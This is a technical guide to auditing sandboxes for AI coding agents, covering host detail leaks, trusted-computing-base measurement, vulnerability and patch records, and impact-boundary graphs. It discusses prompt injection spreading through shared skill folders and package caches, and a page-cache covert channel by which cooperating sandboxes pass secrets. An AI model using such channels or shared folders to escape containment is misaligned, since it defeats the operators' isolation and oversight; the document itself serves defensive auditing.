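Arrakis exposed only the name of the host's processor. gVisor exposed the host's total memory and the product name stored in the host's firmware. Daytona exposed all three, plus the kernel version, microcode revision, interrupt counts, disk partitions, disk statistics, and the disks' model names and serial numbers.

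An exposed detail means something different in each engine, so the column of exposed details doesn't work as a score. Suppose that every product had exposed only the processor's name. In arrakis, the cause is a default Cloud Hypervisor setting that passes the host's processor description to the guest, and an operator can change it. In gVisor, the cause would be a file that nobody has written a substitute for yet, so the operator would have to wait for a new release or contribute the code. In a runc container, the host's kernel answers the query by design. The operator could cover that one file, but the next query would still go to the host kernel.

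Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against concluding that arrakis is more isolated than gVisor just because it exposes one detail rather than two. I would add that some details reveal more than others. Thousands of servers have the same processor model, while a disk's serial number identifies one machine for as long as the disk stays in it.

Daytona's ten also shouldn't be treated as typical of containers. Daytona runs its containers in privileged mode, and another operator can hide some of these details without changing the kind of sandbox. One of the five services that Gao and colleagues checked also ran containers but showed its customers only their own processor cores and memory.

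The probes covered only what a program can learn about the host by reading. None tried to write to anything or use anything up, so a sandbox with a zero may still share resources. For example, e2b's Firecracker microVMs still depend on the host's disks and journal.

### How a listing goes wrong

Daytona's disk results depended on what had run on the host earlier. Before one run, sandbox activity had left a network disk attached to the host. The container's list of partitions did not include that disk, so the two lists differed and the check counted as protected. In the published run, no disk was left over, so the lists matched and the check counted as an exposure. The container had the same access to the host's disks both times, but the leftover disk made it look better isolated in the earlier run. If nothing else changed, Daytona's total would have been nine in that run.

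Andronchik and Lokhmakov advise treating this result as a range, although the total of ten in their table includes it as an exposure. They generally require two runs within an hour to give identical verdicts, and they treat a check that fails this as inconclusive. An auditor can also avoid the problem by comparing individual entries, since the container still lists all the host's other disks even if the host has one extra.

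A match between the sandbox's readings and the host's can also mislead. The test programs in microsandbox and arrakis ran as root, as did the program that took the host's readings, so they all reported the full set of privileges. But root in a microVM has those privileges over the guest kernel, not over the real machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov rightly called the result inconclusive. To settle it, the auditor has to find out which kernel grants the privileges, for example by comparing kernel versions.

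Andronchik and Lokhmakov count an "inconclusive" check as neither a pass nor a fail, but a summary can easily omit this distinction. e2b and microsandbox both passed overall because neither exposed a detail, but e2b had one inconclusive check and microsandbox had two. Each also had two checks that the test could not read. Andronchik and Lokhmakov accept these because the guest kernels do not provide the files. In another audit, a mistyped path would also produce an unreadable result, so the auditor should first confirm that each query works on the host. The inventory should list inconclusive checks as open rows and note what would resolve them.

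The comparison can also miss sharing when a value changes quickly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count the time since the last restart, the system's load and the list of kernel modules as protected in all five products. Gao and colleagues had found that containers received the host's values for all three. Daytona may replace these files, but a plain text comparison could also explain part of the disagreement, because the time since restart differs at every reading. It would not explain the module list, which rarely changes. If a value only rises, the auditor can read it on the host, in the sandbox, and on the host again. If the sandbox's value lies between the two host readings, it is very probably the host's.

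### What a separate kernel leaves shared

Docker runs each agent in its own microVM, with a separate copy of Docker's engine for building and running containers. Each microVM has its own kernel, which should remove most of the kernel rows from the inventory. The remaining shared resources are mostly there because developers want them, and Docker documents them in unusual detail.

The project folder is the main example of a shared resource. By default, the command that starts an agent mounts the current directory with read and write access, so the agent and the developer edit the same files. A hard link is a second name for an existing file, so if the folder contains a hard link to a file elsewhere, the agent can read and change that file too. Docker's access rules don't prevent this because they check the path, which is inside the folder. To find hard links, an auditor can search the folder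 for files with more than one name.

In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy and the original is read-only. Docker stresses that the agent can still read the original. This includes everything under the project's root, even files that Git ignores, such as the .env files where many developers keep passwords. A third mode mounts no project. The inventory should record each sandbox's mode, since one product can offer several.

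Auditors should distinguish between reading a credential and using it. Docker's proxy on the host adds the keys for AI services to outgoing requests, so the keys never enter the microVM. An SSH agent, a program that holds the private keys for logging in to other machines, also stays on the host. But Docker connects the sandbox to it by default, so any process in the sandbox can use it to authenticate or sign data. For these keys, the auditor should list nobody in the "read" column and note separately that the sandbox can use them.

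Sandboxes also share smaller items that few auditors would think of. A sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard, though it can't read the text already there. Installed packages and other files in the microVM survive a restart and disappear only when the user deletes the sandbox, so a task may start with changes left by an earlier one.

Docker's sandboxes have no direct network connection to one another, but they can share a folder of "skills", which are instructions and scripts for agents. If one sandbox can write to the folder, an agent in another may later use what it wrote. Docker acknowledges that this puts the participating sandboxes inside the same trust boundary. Its security overview describes the folder as read-only by default in one passage, but in another as writable unless the user opts out. An existing sandbox also keeps its old mounts until someone recreates it. The auditor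 therefore has to check each running sandbox by trying to create a harmless file in the folder and looking for it from another sandbox.

The inventory also has to cover tool servers that run outside the microVM. Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside programs. Docker runs local MCP servers on the host, and a server that starts a container uses the host's Docker engine, not the sandbox's. Docker tells users to treat these servers as "trusted host integrations". For each MCP server the agent can reach, the auditor has to make a separate inventory of the server's own resources, including its files, network access and credentials, because the agent may be able to use any of them through the server's tools.

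## Measure the trusted computing base

After listing the shared resources, the auditor identifies the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the sharing to stay safe. The auditor can easily count too little. A product page may give the size of one small program and leave out the kernel underneath it, and a few permitted system calls may still reach most of the file system.

### Which components count

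The count starts from one property. Take "No program in the sandbox can change a host file, except in the folder or disk image that the operator gave it." The auditor then works through four steps:

1. Follow a file write from the test program to the host's disk, and list every component that checks, translates or carries out the request.
2. Add whatever sets up the restrictions or can alter them, including the mount list that a person wrote.
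3. Suppose, for each component in turn, that an attacker controls it. If the attacker could then change a forbidden file, the component is in the TCB.
4. Note whether that component's failure would be enough alone, or only together with another failure.

In a container, the test program calls the host kernel directly. All of the kernel's code runs with the same privileges, so an attacker who takes over its networking code can also alter files. The trusted computing base therefore includes the whole kernel, along with runc and Docker's background service, which set up the container's mounts and restrictions.

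gVisor adds the Sentry and the Gofer. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, noted that a compromised Sentry could not read or write files directly, because only the Gofer had access to them. With directfs, now the default, the Sentry holds handles to the mounted project folder, so the protection no longer covers that folder. To change any other host file, an attacker who controlled the Sentry would still need a second failure, such as a flaw in the host kernel. The Gofer opens host files, so its failure exposes every file that the Gofer itself can reach.

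Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* explains that KVM handles the virtual processors and memory. When the guest uses an emulated device, KVM stops the virtual processor and passes control to Firecracker, which does the device's work and hands control back. KVM and Firecracker both process data that the guest chose, so both belong to the TCB. A helper program, the jailer, sets up Firecracker's restrictions, gives up its special privileges and then starts Firecracker as an ordinary process. The guest kernel is outside the TCB, as in Nagashima's list.

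| Component | Container (runc) | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | Enough alone | Enough alone | Enough alone |
| Host kernel | Enough alone, through most system calls | Enough alone, through calls that the Sentry and Gofer make | Enough alone, through KVM and calls that Firecracker makes |
| Set-up programs | Enough alone | Enough alone | Enough alone |
| Program between the sandbox and the host kernel | None | Sentry: needs a second failure. Gofer: enough alone, for files it can reach | Firecracker: needs a second failure |
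| Guest kernel | None | None | Outside the TCB |

The auditor has to confirm a finding of "needs a second failure" on the running system, because it depends on restrictions that a product may not apply. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested three microVM products and found that the host-side processes of all three had full root privileges. e2b, which runs Firecracker, still had a system call filter, but microsandbox had none, so a flaw in microsandbox's virtual machine monitor would probably be enough by itself for an escape.

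### How a device or a mount enlarges the TCB

Each emulated device adds code that handles data chosen by the guest. In 2024, *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* said Firecracker connected its virtual disk and network card by a simple method instead of PCI, the more common standard. Firecracker has since gained PCI support, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov list a 2026 vulnerability in it that could let a guest corrupt the Firecracker process's memory. Because the amount of code in Firecracker can vary, an auditor should list the devices that a product turns on.

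Mounting a host folder in a microVM also adds code to the TCB, because a host program that answers the guest's file requests has to keep each one inside the shared folder. Firecracker has no file-sharing device, so its TCB contains no file server. Kata Containers, which runs containers inside virtual machines, does share files with the host. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) likens its method to the link between gVisor's Sentry and Gofer. Docker's agent sandboxes mount the project folder into a microVM by default, so an auditor would need to find out which program serves that folder.

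The TCB for a different property may not include the host kernel. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes a design meant to keep an agent's data secret from the cloud company that owns the machine. Its TCB contains processors and graphics processors that protect memory in hardware, plus the paper's own runtime, Omega. It excludes the host kernel and the company's management software because the design assumes that an attacker controls them. The paper's security claim doesn't cover denial of service. The design also doesn't protect the host from the agent, so for the file property above, the TCB on the same machine would include the host kernel.

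### Four measures of the code

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of source code | Run a line counter on the installed version | Which lines a sandbox can reach |
| System calls that the filter permits | Read the filter on every thread of the host-side process | How much kernel code lies behind each call |
| System calls in a trace | Record the host-side process's calls during a workload | Calls that another workload or an attacker would make |
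| Kernel code executed | Run the workload on a kernel built to record which lines run | Who chose the data, and code that these workloads never triggered |

#### Lines of source code

| Component | Lines | Year | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 5.4.13, as compiled for one study | 806,318 | 2020 | Anjali and colleagues |
| Firecracker | About 50,000 | 2020 | Agache and colleagues |
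| Firecracker | 85,000 | 2026 | Andronchik and Lokhmakov |
| libkrun, the engine in microsandbox | 72,000 | 2026 | Andronchik and Lokhmakov |
| runc | 310,000 | 2026 | Andronchik and Lokhmakov |

The Linux figure comes from a tool that counts only executable lines in the compiled parts of the kernel. The full source tree, which includes drivers for hardware that most machines lack, has tens of millions of lines. The runc figure looks high for a program that mainly configures kernel features, so an auditor should check whether the figure includes libraries copied from other projects.

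Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no figure for gVisor's size. Anjali and colleagues report that it covered 237 Linux system calls in November 2019, and *G-Fuzz* (2024) reports 260 in a release from January 2021, but these counts don't measure the size of its code. The source code is public, so the auditor can measure the installed version directly. An old figure would not be reliable, since Firecracker's published size, for example, rose by 70% in six years.

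For the file property, the TCB includes the host kernel in every design. With the kernel included, the total is about 891,000 lines for Firecracker and about 1,116,000 for runc. These sums combine counts from different dates and methods, but the totals differ far less than the headline sizes. Firecracker's advantage is that the guest can reach less of the kernel, which a line count doesn't measure.

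#### System calls that the filter permits

In 2020, Anjali and colleagues reported that Docker's default filter allowed all but 44 of about 350 system calls. Firecracker's filter allowed 36, and gVisor's allowed 53, or 68 if the operator let sandboxes use the host's networking code. By 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 55 for Firecracker and 84 for gVisor. Docker's default filter by then allowed 361 calls unconditionally.

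A system call filter can be much tighter on Firecracker or the Sentry than on a container, because developers know in advance which host calls those programs need, whatever the agent runs inside the sandbox.

A count of permitted system calls gives every call equal weight, although one may lead to very little code and another to a whole driver. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Nabla Containers, an IBM design that permits only seven calls. Two of these are the ordinary read and write calls, so the design still depends on the host's file system, networking and memory management.

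The count also leaves out limits on arguments. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) describes three settings: no filter, a list of permitted calls, and a list that also restricts their arguments. Two Firecracker installations could both permit 36 calls, while one accepts any argument values and the other accepts only a few.

An auditor has to read the filter on every thread, because Linux can apply a different filter to each. In arrakis, 32 of the 33 threads of Cloud Hypervisor, its virtual machine monitor, had a filter, but the lead thread did not. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had read only the lead thread in earlier runs, so they missed the filters on the others. They could not extract the list of calls that arrakis's filter permits, so there is no count to compare with 55 and 84. In microsandbox and Daytona, no thread had a filter.

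#### System calls in a trace

Andronchik and Lokhmakov then recorded which host system calls each product made under two loads. The light load printed a line of text 100 times, and the heavy load started Python and loaded two data-analysis libraries 100 times.

| Product | Distinct host calls, light load | Distinct host calls, heavy load | Filter on the host-side process | Risky interfaces reachable, of 14 |
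|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | 5 | 8 | On 32 of 33 threads, not the lead thread | 12 |
| e2b | 13 | 13 | 55 calls, all 5 threads | 7 |
| microsandbox | 22 | 25 | None on 16 threads | 11 |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 calls, all 30 threads | 5 |
| Daytona | 57 | 62 | None on 15 threads | 11 |

The total number of calls is much less useful. Under the heavy load, gVisor made 1,300,859 calls and Firecracker made 16,658. The gap exists mainly because Firecracker's guest kernel handles most calls itself, so they never appear in a trace of the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against treating the gap as a security finding.

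Even the number of distinct system calls is only a lower limit on how many an attacker could use. Firecracker used 13 of its 55 permitted calls, but an attacker who took over the process could also use the other 42. gVisor's trace covered the Sentry but not the Gofer, so it may have missed some file operations.

Zhan and colleagues explain why the two usual ways to list a program's calls are inaccurate. A trace misses calls in code that did not run. Analysis of the program's code finds those calls but also lists some the program can never make, because it cannot always tell which function the program will jump to. The researchers combine the two methods by allowing the calls found by analysis but checking the doubtful ones as they happen. This suits a fixed program such as a virtual machine monitor.

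#### Kernel code executed

Anjali and colleagues measured the kernel code that runs behind system calls. They ran four workloads for ten minutes each: computing, sending network data, allocating memory, and reading and writing files. They used a specially built kernel to record every line that ran, and left out lines that ran just as often on an idle machine.

| Setting | Host kernel lines executed | Share of 806,318 |
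|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux processes | 63,163 | 7.83% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.59% |
| Containers | 90,595 | 11.23% |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.31% |

All three kinds of sandbox used more host kernel code than ordinary processes did. Some of the extra code was in additional components such as KVM, which accounted for about 6,000 lines under Firecracker and 3,500 under gVisor in the computing test. Much of the rest was additional checks inside functions that ordinary processes also used.

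The file test is the most relevant to the file property. By the study's overlap counts, the test ran about 63,000 lines of host kernel code under Firecracker, 72,000 in a container and 79,000 under gVisor. Although gVisor handled files in the Sentry, it still needed the host's file system code.

gVisor may still isolate better than a container, because the measure counts a function's lines once, regardless of how often the function is called or which program chooses the details of the request. In the memory test, the container's workload called one memory-mapping function in the host kernel more than a million times. gVisor called it 5,382 times, because the Sentry requests memory in 16 MB blocks and divides them up itself. The Sentry also chose the details of those requests, whereas the untrusted program chose them in the container.

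The workloads were also benign, so the figures show how much kernel code normal work depends on, not how much an attacker could reach. A hostile program in a container can try about 300 permitted system calls and reach kernel code that none of the four tests touched. Under gVisor, it would first have to take over the Sentry and would then be permitted far fewer calls.

They are also six years old. Anjali and colleagues ran gVisor in a mode that uses KVM, while the mode that *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* calls systrap relies on seccomp, so the KVM lines would not apply to it. An auditor with time to measure only one thing should probably read the filters, because that takes minutes, while recording kernel coverage requires a specially built kernel and a spare machine.

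### Why arrakis came out both best and worst

In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's results, arrakis used the fewest host system calls but had the most reachable risky interfaces, although the two counts apply to different kernels.

The low count comes from a trace of Cloud Hypervisor on the host. KVM runs the guest through a single system call, however much kernel code that call executes, so a microVM produces a short list of system calls. Cloud Hypervisor may shorten the list further, since its default disk code can queue many requests for the kernel without a separate call for each.

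The high count comes from probes inside the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose 14 kernel interfaces linked to known families of vulnerabilities. Nine are system calls or features reached through them, three are device files, and two are kernel control files. An interface counts as reachable if a kernel passes the request to the code that handles it.

To compare the counts, an auditor has to know which kernel handled the system calls. In Daytona it was the host's, so the 11 reachable interfaces are part of the TCB for the file property. In gVisor, the Sentry handles calls first, and it rejects at least two of the 14 as unsupported. In a microVM, a program's system calls go to the guest kernel, which the attacker may control under the file property's assumptions. An auditor can therefore learn little about the host from most of arrakis's 12.

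Andronchik and Lokhmakov credit e2b's lower count to Firecracker's filter, but that filter restricts the Firecracker process on the host and doesn't apply to calls from a guest program to the guest kernel. A more restrictive guest kernel or a guest user with fewer permissions would explain the count better, and they note that e2b's image denies ordinary users access to most device files. They also write that arrakis would have scored 14 if they had read only the lead thread's filter. The count may therefore mix probes inside the guest with readings from the host, so it shouldn't be used to rank the five products.

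One of the 12 points in arrakis's score does concern the host. Its guest can open /dev/kvm, so a program in the sandbox could probably start a second virtual machine inside the first. The host's KVM code would have to support that second machine, which adds code to the TCB that the other microVMs do not expose. Without this device, arrakis would have scored 11, the same as Daytona, but the host kernel would account for far less of arrakis's score than of Daytona's.

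An auditor can correct the comparison by adding a column for the kernel that handled each probe. To measure isolation from the host, the auditor would count only requests that cause work on the host. The original counts become relevant for isolation between two agents in one microVM, because the guest kernel is then part of the TCB. The same column would help with device files. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 15 in gVisor, between 116 and 170 in the microVMs and 268 in Daytona, but many of those in a microVM belong to the guest kernel.

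### Size is not the number of flaws

A small program can have more flaws than a large one, so an auditor can't use a TCB measurement to predict how many flaws an attacker would find. The measurement does show where a flaw would matter and where to look for evidence about quality, such as published vulnerabilities and testing.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov collected the vulnerabilities published between May 2024 and May 2026. An "escape" here is a flaw that could let a sandboxed program act on the host, even if nobody has published a complete attack. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program large amounts of malformed or unexpected input.

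| Engine | Published vulnerabilities | Classed as escapes | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 test programs, compiled but not run automatically |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with public results |
| runc | 4 | 4 | 2 test programs, run by an outside service |

Firecracker has the shortest known filter of the five, yet both of its vulnerabilities were possible escapes. One is described as a bug in Firecracker's PCI code and the other as a bug in the jailer, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest that both were in the part of the kernel that the filter still allows. A filter limits what an attacker can do after taking over Firecracker, but it cannot prevent the takeover or correct a mistake in the jailer. The programs in front of the kernel therefore need their own rows in the TCB list.

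The counts are too small to support a ranking, since a difference between two and three vulnerabilities over two years could easily be chance. The types of flaw are more informative. All four of runc's vulnerabilities in that period were escapes, as were 13 of the 16 in its whole history. Three published together in November 2025 resembled at least three earlier flaws in how runc handles special file systems and mounts. An auditor therefore has good reason to examine a runc sandbox's mount settings first.

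The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same period. Many affect drivers or features that a particular host does not use, so the total overstates the number of ways out of a container. But a container exposes its host to any that an unprivileged program can trigger. In a microVM, most would affect only the guest kernel, and the Sentry stops many requests before they reach the host kernel.

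### When no recorded vulnerabilities means that no one looked

A flaw enters the public record only if it exists, somebody finds it, and somebody publishes it. Roughly:

recorded vulnerabilities = flaws × share found × share published

Suppose two programs have 20 flaws each. Researchers find and publish ten of the flaws in the first, and its developers fix them. Nobody searches the second. An auditor who chose the program with fewer published flaws would pick the second, which still has 20 flaws, over the first, which now has ten.

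libkrun resembles the second program. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published vulnerabilities, no public fuzzing and no academic study of it. They exclude it from their vulnerability ranking and call its remaining flaws unmeasured, which is the right treatment. Red Hat or others may have tested it privately, but an auditor can't rely on tests whose existence nobody has confirmed.

Fuzzing shows that someone is looking for bugs, but only if the fuzzer actually runs. Cloud Hypervisor's developers wrote 18 fuzzing programs, but their automatic checks confirm only that the programs still compile. One of the programs covers the emulated disk, where an outside researcher found Cloud Hypervisor's first published escape by hand. Regular fuzzing might have caught it earlier, though nobody has tested that.

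gVisor has the strongest public evidence of search. Google runs syzkaller, a fuzzer that generates sequences of system calls, against it continuously and publishes the results. *G-Fuzz* adds a fuzzer that steers its tests towards chosen parts of gVisor's code, and reports that it significantly outperformed the leading kernel fuzzer.

However, none of gVisor's three recent vulnerabilities was publicly credited to a fuzzer. This doesn't show that the fuzzing failed, because gVisor's developers usually fix a flaw first and publish a vulnerability record months later, if at all. Flaws that syzkaller found early may have no record, which would make the published ones a biased sample.

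Private work can bias the comparison in the other direction. Amazon may well fuzz Firecracker internally, but "no public fuzzing" describes only what an auditor can verify.

### Patches that reach the product

A fix reduces risk only after the operator installs it. For every published vulnerability in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and nearly all of those in runc, the fix came out on the day of the announcement. The matching dates reveal little about how quickly the developers worked, because they and the finders had agreed to keep each flaw secret until a fix was ready. The longer delays occurred in the products built on these engines.

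- Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while the engine's developers published 12 newer releases. Two of the missing fixes were for serious vulnerabilities, and one had been available for at least 90 days.
- The default version of Firecracker in self-hosted e2b lacked a fix that had been available for at least 44 days. Customers of the hosted service can't see which version they are using.
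- Daytona's standard installation had every recent runc fix, because it gets runc from Docker. An operator who installed Ubuntu's own runc package instead would have missed three, since Ubuntu judged them too difficult to add to that version.

Daytona's containers share the host kernel, unlike arrakis's microVMs, yet Daytona was more up to date. An auditor therefore needs the version of each TCB component on the running machine, not just the product's name and kind of sandbox.

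gVisor requires a different check. Its last four vulnerabilities became public between 165 and 458 days after a release had fixed them. Operators who followed the releases were safe early. But an auditor who searched only for published vulnerabilities could have passed an outdated gVisor for more than a year, so the age of the installed release matters even when the search finds nothing.

### Protections that a product turns off or prevents

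Operators can add Linux protections around a TCB component to contain its failure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered seven, including system call filters, reduced root privileges, and limits on the number of processes, in each of five products. In eight of the 35 cases, the protection was on by default. Operators could apparently add it in 16 more, but six would require a change to the product's source code. The remaining five cases involved SELinux, a system of access rules, which they couldn't check because the test machine used a different one.

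| Product | On by default | Operator could apparently add | Needs a source code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| e2b | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| arrakis | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Daytona | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| microsandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The first column is not a like-for-like comparison, because these protections are part of the main barrier in gVisor but a second barrier behind the virtual machine in a microVM. The last column is fairer because it shows what an operator cannot fix. Daytona's privileged mode rules out four of the protections in that column, and its settings don't offer the fifth, a limit on the number of processes. The lack of a process limit affects availability even if no component has a flaw.

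The middle column is less certain because Andronchik and Lokhmakov read the source code to see whether an operator could add each protection, but did not run the product with it added. They suspect that some protections would stop a microVM from working, especially separate user identities, because the monitor needs access to /dev/kvm. Before recommending a protection, an auditor should turn it on in a test installation and run the team's normal agent tasks.

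For the opening example, the audit file might contain this entry: "The host kernel is version 6.8. Its failure alone would let a test change any host file. The container has no filter. The kernel was last updated 40 days ago and undergoes continuous public fuzzing." The entry for a component like libkrun would end with "There is no public evidence that anyone has searched it for vulnerabilities", never "It has no vulnerabilities".

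## Draw the impact boundary of each shared resource

The audit file now lists the code that each protection depends on. The operator also needs to know who would be affected if that code failed, or if an agent misused a permission it already has. To find out, the auditor draws a graph of the sandboxes, the people around them and the things they could lose, then traces what one sandbox can affect.

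### Where the term comes from

*CelluOS*, a talk on research at the University of British Columbia (Agrawal, 2025), defines an impact boundary as the set of domains that a faulty or malicious domain affects. A domain is anything that runs, such as a process, a virtual machine or a kernel. The talk pairs the impact boundary with the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of domains that a given domain relies on. Both sets can be found by following the same dependency graph in opposite directions.

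In *OSmosis*, the same group (Agrawal, Achermann and Seltzer, 2023) had used such a graph to count the steps, or hops, from each of two programs to the first resource they both depend on. In their example of a virtual machine and an ordinary process on one host, sharing begins four hops from one and two from the other, and they take the smaller number, two, as the isolation level. The hop count measures how far apart two programs are, but not what one could do to the other.

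The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses the more common term "blast radius" for what an agent can still affect after a sandbox has confined it. People who use the term often don't say which protections they assume are working. "Impact boundary" can be just as vague, but drawing the graph forces the auditor to state those assumptions. Agrawal's definition covers only things that run, so an audit has to add assets such as source code and passwords.

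### A graph of who can affect whom

The nodes of the graph are parties, such as sandboxes and developers, and assets, such as a code repository. Each shared resource in the inventory adds one or more arrows, called edges, from whoever acts to whoever or whatever feels the effect:

- A write edge from X to Y means that X can change Y, or change something that Y uses.
- A read edge from X to Y means that X can learn something that belongs to Y.
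- An exhaust edge from X to Y means that X can use up something that Y needs.

These labels match the inventory's columns and fit a distinction in Agrawal's talk. Two programs that share a file can affect each other's confidentiality, integrity and availability, but two that just draw on a common pool, such as a control group's memory allowance, can affect only each other's availability. A common pool therefore gets only exhaust edges.

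The impact boundary of a sandbox is everything that the edges reach from it, but a path can't always continue through a node. If A can write to B, A may be able to control what B does, so the path continues to whatever B can affect. If A can only read B's files or slow B down, A can't use B's permissions and the path stops at B. So:

boundary of A = every node reached from A by any number of write edges, followed by one edge of any kind

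If A can read a password, the auditor adds an edge from A to whatever the password opens and labels the edge according to the permissions the password grants.

With ordinary programs, an auditor can sometimes stop tracing a path at a file that the next program treats only as data. Prompt injection makes this unsafe with agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) therefore assumes that an attacker who gets text in front of an agent controls all its later tool calls. This assumption is pessimistic because many injected instructions fail, but an auditor can't reliably predict which ones will. Any text that one agent can write and another will read should count as a write edge.

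If followed strictly, the method puts every sandbox on a machine inside every other sandbox's boundary, because they all share a processor. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this with an exclusion set, a list of shared resources the user has decided to ignore. The auditor should write down this list, with a reason for each entry. For example, sharing a processor may be acceptable between two tasks from one developer but not between tasks from two customers.

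The graph should also include access a sandbox could obtain later. CellulOS, the group's experimental operating system, has one kind of edge for a resource a program holds and another for a resource it can request. If a sandbox starts without network access but its harness grants every request for it, the auditor should draw the network edges from the start.

### The package cache as an example

Suppose that sandbox A can write to the package cache and that sandbox B installs libraries from it. B also holds a credential that lets it change a code repository. The graph has three nodes, A, B and the repository, and two edges:

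A → B (write, through the cache)
B → repository (write, through the credential)

The auditor starts at A. The cache edge leads to B, because B runs whatever it installs. B's credential then leads to the repository, and no edges leave the repository in this drawing. A's boundary is therefore B and the repository, although A holds no credential and has no connection to the repository.

The auditor can now test two changes.

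| Configuration | What A can affect | What B can affect |
|---|---|---|
| As described | B, repository | Repository |
| Cache read-only for A | Nothing by writing | Repository |
| Credential removed from B | B | Nothing |
| Both changes | Nothing by writing | Nothing |

Making the cache read-only protects B from A, but not from other causes of failure, such as an instruction hidden in a bug report. Removing the credential protects the repository whatever makes B go wrong, but A could still make B's tests pass when they should fail. If B's task includes saving its work, the operator can't remove the credential entirely, but can limit it so that B can only propose changes for a person to approve. The repository then stays in the boundary, but B can harm it only if the reviewer misses a bad change.

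Even if a cache is read-only to A, A can influence its contents when a service downloads any package A requests and stores it for everyone. The auditor should ask who chooses the contents as well as who can edit the files.

The real graph continues past the repository to the developers who download its code and the customers who run the product. The auditor can stop at an independent check, such as a review or a signature that somebody verifies, and should name that check. For example, an operator can confirm or refute the claim that "the boundary ends at the repository because a second developer reviews every change."

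### One boundary with every protection working, another with one broken

So far the example has assumed that permissions work, so a read-only folder stays read-only. An audit also needs boundaries for when permissions fail. To draw them, the auditor picks one component of the TCB, assumes an attacker controls it, adds the edges the attacker would gain, and traces the graph again.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the components of an agent system's TCB as the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy, and the program that permits or rejects each action under that policy. It excludes the model because the security argument should hold whatever the model does. Including the policy is useful to an auditor because a mistake in a rule can do as much damage as a bug in code.

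Take the example with the read-only cache, and suppose that A and B are ordinary containers on one host.

| Component that fails | What A can affect |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing by writing |
| The mount rule that makes the cache read-only | B, repository |
| The host kernel | Every sandbox and file on the host, and whatever their credentials open |

In the last row, where the host kernel has failed, the operator's read-only cache gives no protection, because the kernel enforces the restriction. The operator's other fix, removing the credential, still protects the repository, provided that no copy remains elsewhere on the host. A proxy that keeps keys out of the sandbox, like the one in Docker's product, shrinks the boundary while the protections work. If the proxy runs on the same host, a kernel failure puts its keys back inside the boundary.

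Agrawal gives an example in which the two boundaries differ. A small database and another application ran as ordinary processes on Linux, and a query of the graph showed that the database could control the application. In the talk, control means being able to affect another program's availability. When the database ran inside a virtual machine, the query found nothing that the database could control. But the virtual machine, which Linux treats as one more process, could still control the application. The database would have to take over that process first, so the application is now outside the ordinary boundary but inside the one that assumes a failure.

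An auditor can start by drawing graphs for the components that the TCB list marks "enough alone". For each of the others, the auditor can note which second failure would be necessary and postpone drawing the graph until evidence suggests that either failure is likely.

### When sandboxes share cached files

The page cache, where the kernel keeps file contents in memory, can have different edges in different configurations. Linux organises the cache by file, not by process, so if two sandboxes read the same file from a shared image, the kernel can serve both from one copy. Reading from memory is much faster than reading from disk, so one sandbox can time its read to infer whether the other recently used that part of the file. This is a read edge between the sandboxes, even though neither has permission to see the other.

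*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* measured how far this effect crosses stronger boundaries. The researchers compared how long one sandbox took to read part of a file when another sandbox had already read it and when it had not.

| Sandbox | Where its files come from | Did the other sandbox's read show up? |
|---|---|---|
| Docker container | Image layers on the host | Yes |
| gVisor, in systrap and KVM modes | Image layers on the host | Yes |
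| Kata with QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor | Host folder shared into the virtual machine | Yes |
| Kata with QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor or Firecracker | Virtual disk kept in a host file, host caching on | Yes |
| The same three | Virtual disk kept in a host file, host caching bypassed | No |
| The same three | Virtual disk on a dedicated storage device | No |
| QEMU virtual machine | Disk image on the host, host caching on | Yes |
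| QEMU virtual machine | Disk image on the host, host caching bypassed | No |

For the Kata virtual disks, the researchers divided the average time without an earlier read by the average time with one. With host caching on, the ratio was between 1.70 and 2.84, a clear speed-up from the earlier read. The ratio was between 0.79 and 1.03 with caching bypassed and between 0.89 and 1.03 on a dedicated device, with no consistent speed-up in either case. For Firecracker, bypassing the cache lowered the ratio from 1.79 to 1.03.

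The storage setting therefore predicts the leak better than the kind of sandbox. An inventory for Firecracker needs a page-cache row if the microVMs' disks are backed by the same host file and the host caches it. Bypassing the cache removes this read edge but loses the memory savings that led DeepSeek to share cached files deliberately.

A busy host does not protect against this either. When the researchers added background programs that read files continuously, the difference in speed between disk and memory reads grew, because the programs slowed disk reads much more.

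In tests, two cooperating sandboxes could also use the effect to send data to each other. Docker containers sent about 478 bits a second without errors. gVisor sandboxes sent 357 in KVM mode, with an error rate of 0.06%, and 291 in systrap mode, with an error rate of about 2%. At the slowest rate, sending a 32-character key would take about a second, plus time to repeat some data to correct errors. An operator may give one sandbox a secret and another network access, so that no sandbox has both. That separation could fail if hostile code ran in both sandboxes and they shared cached files.

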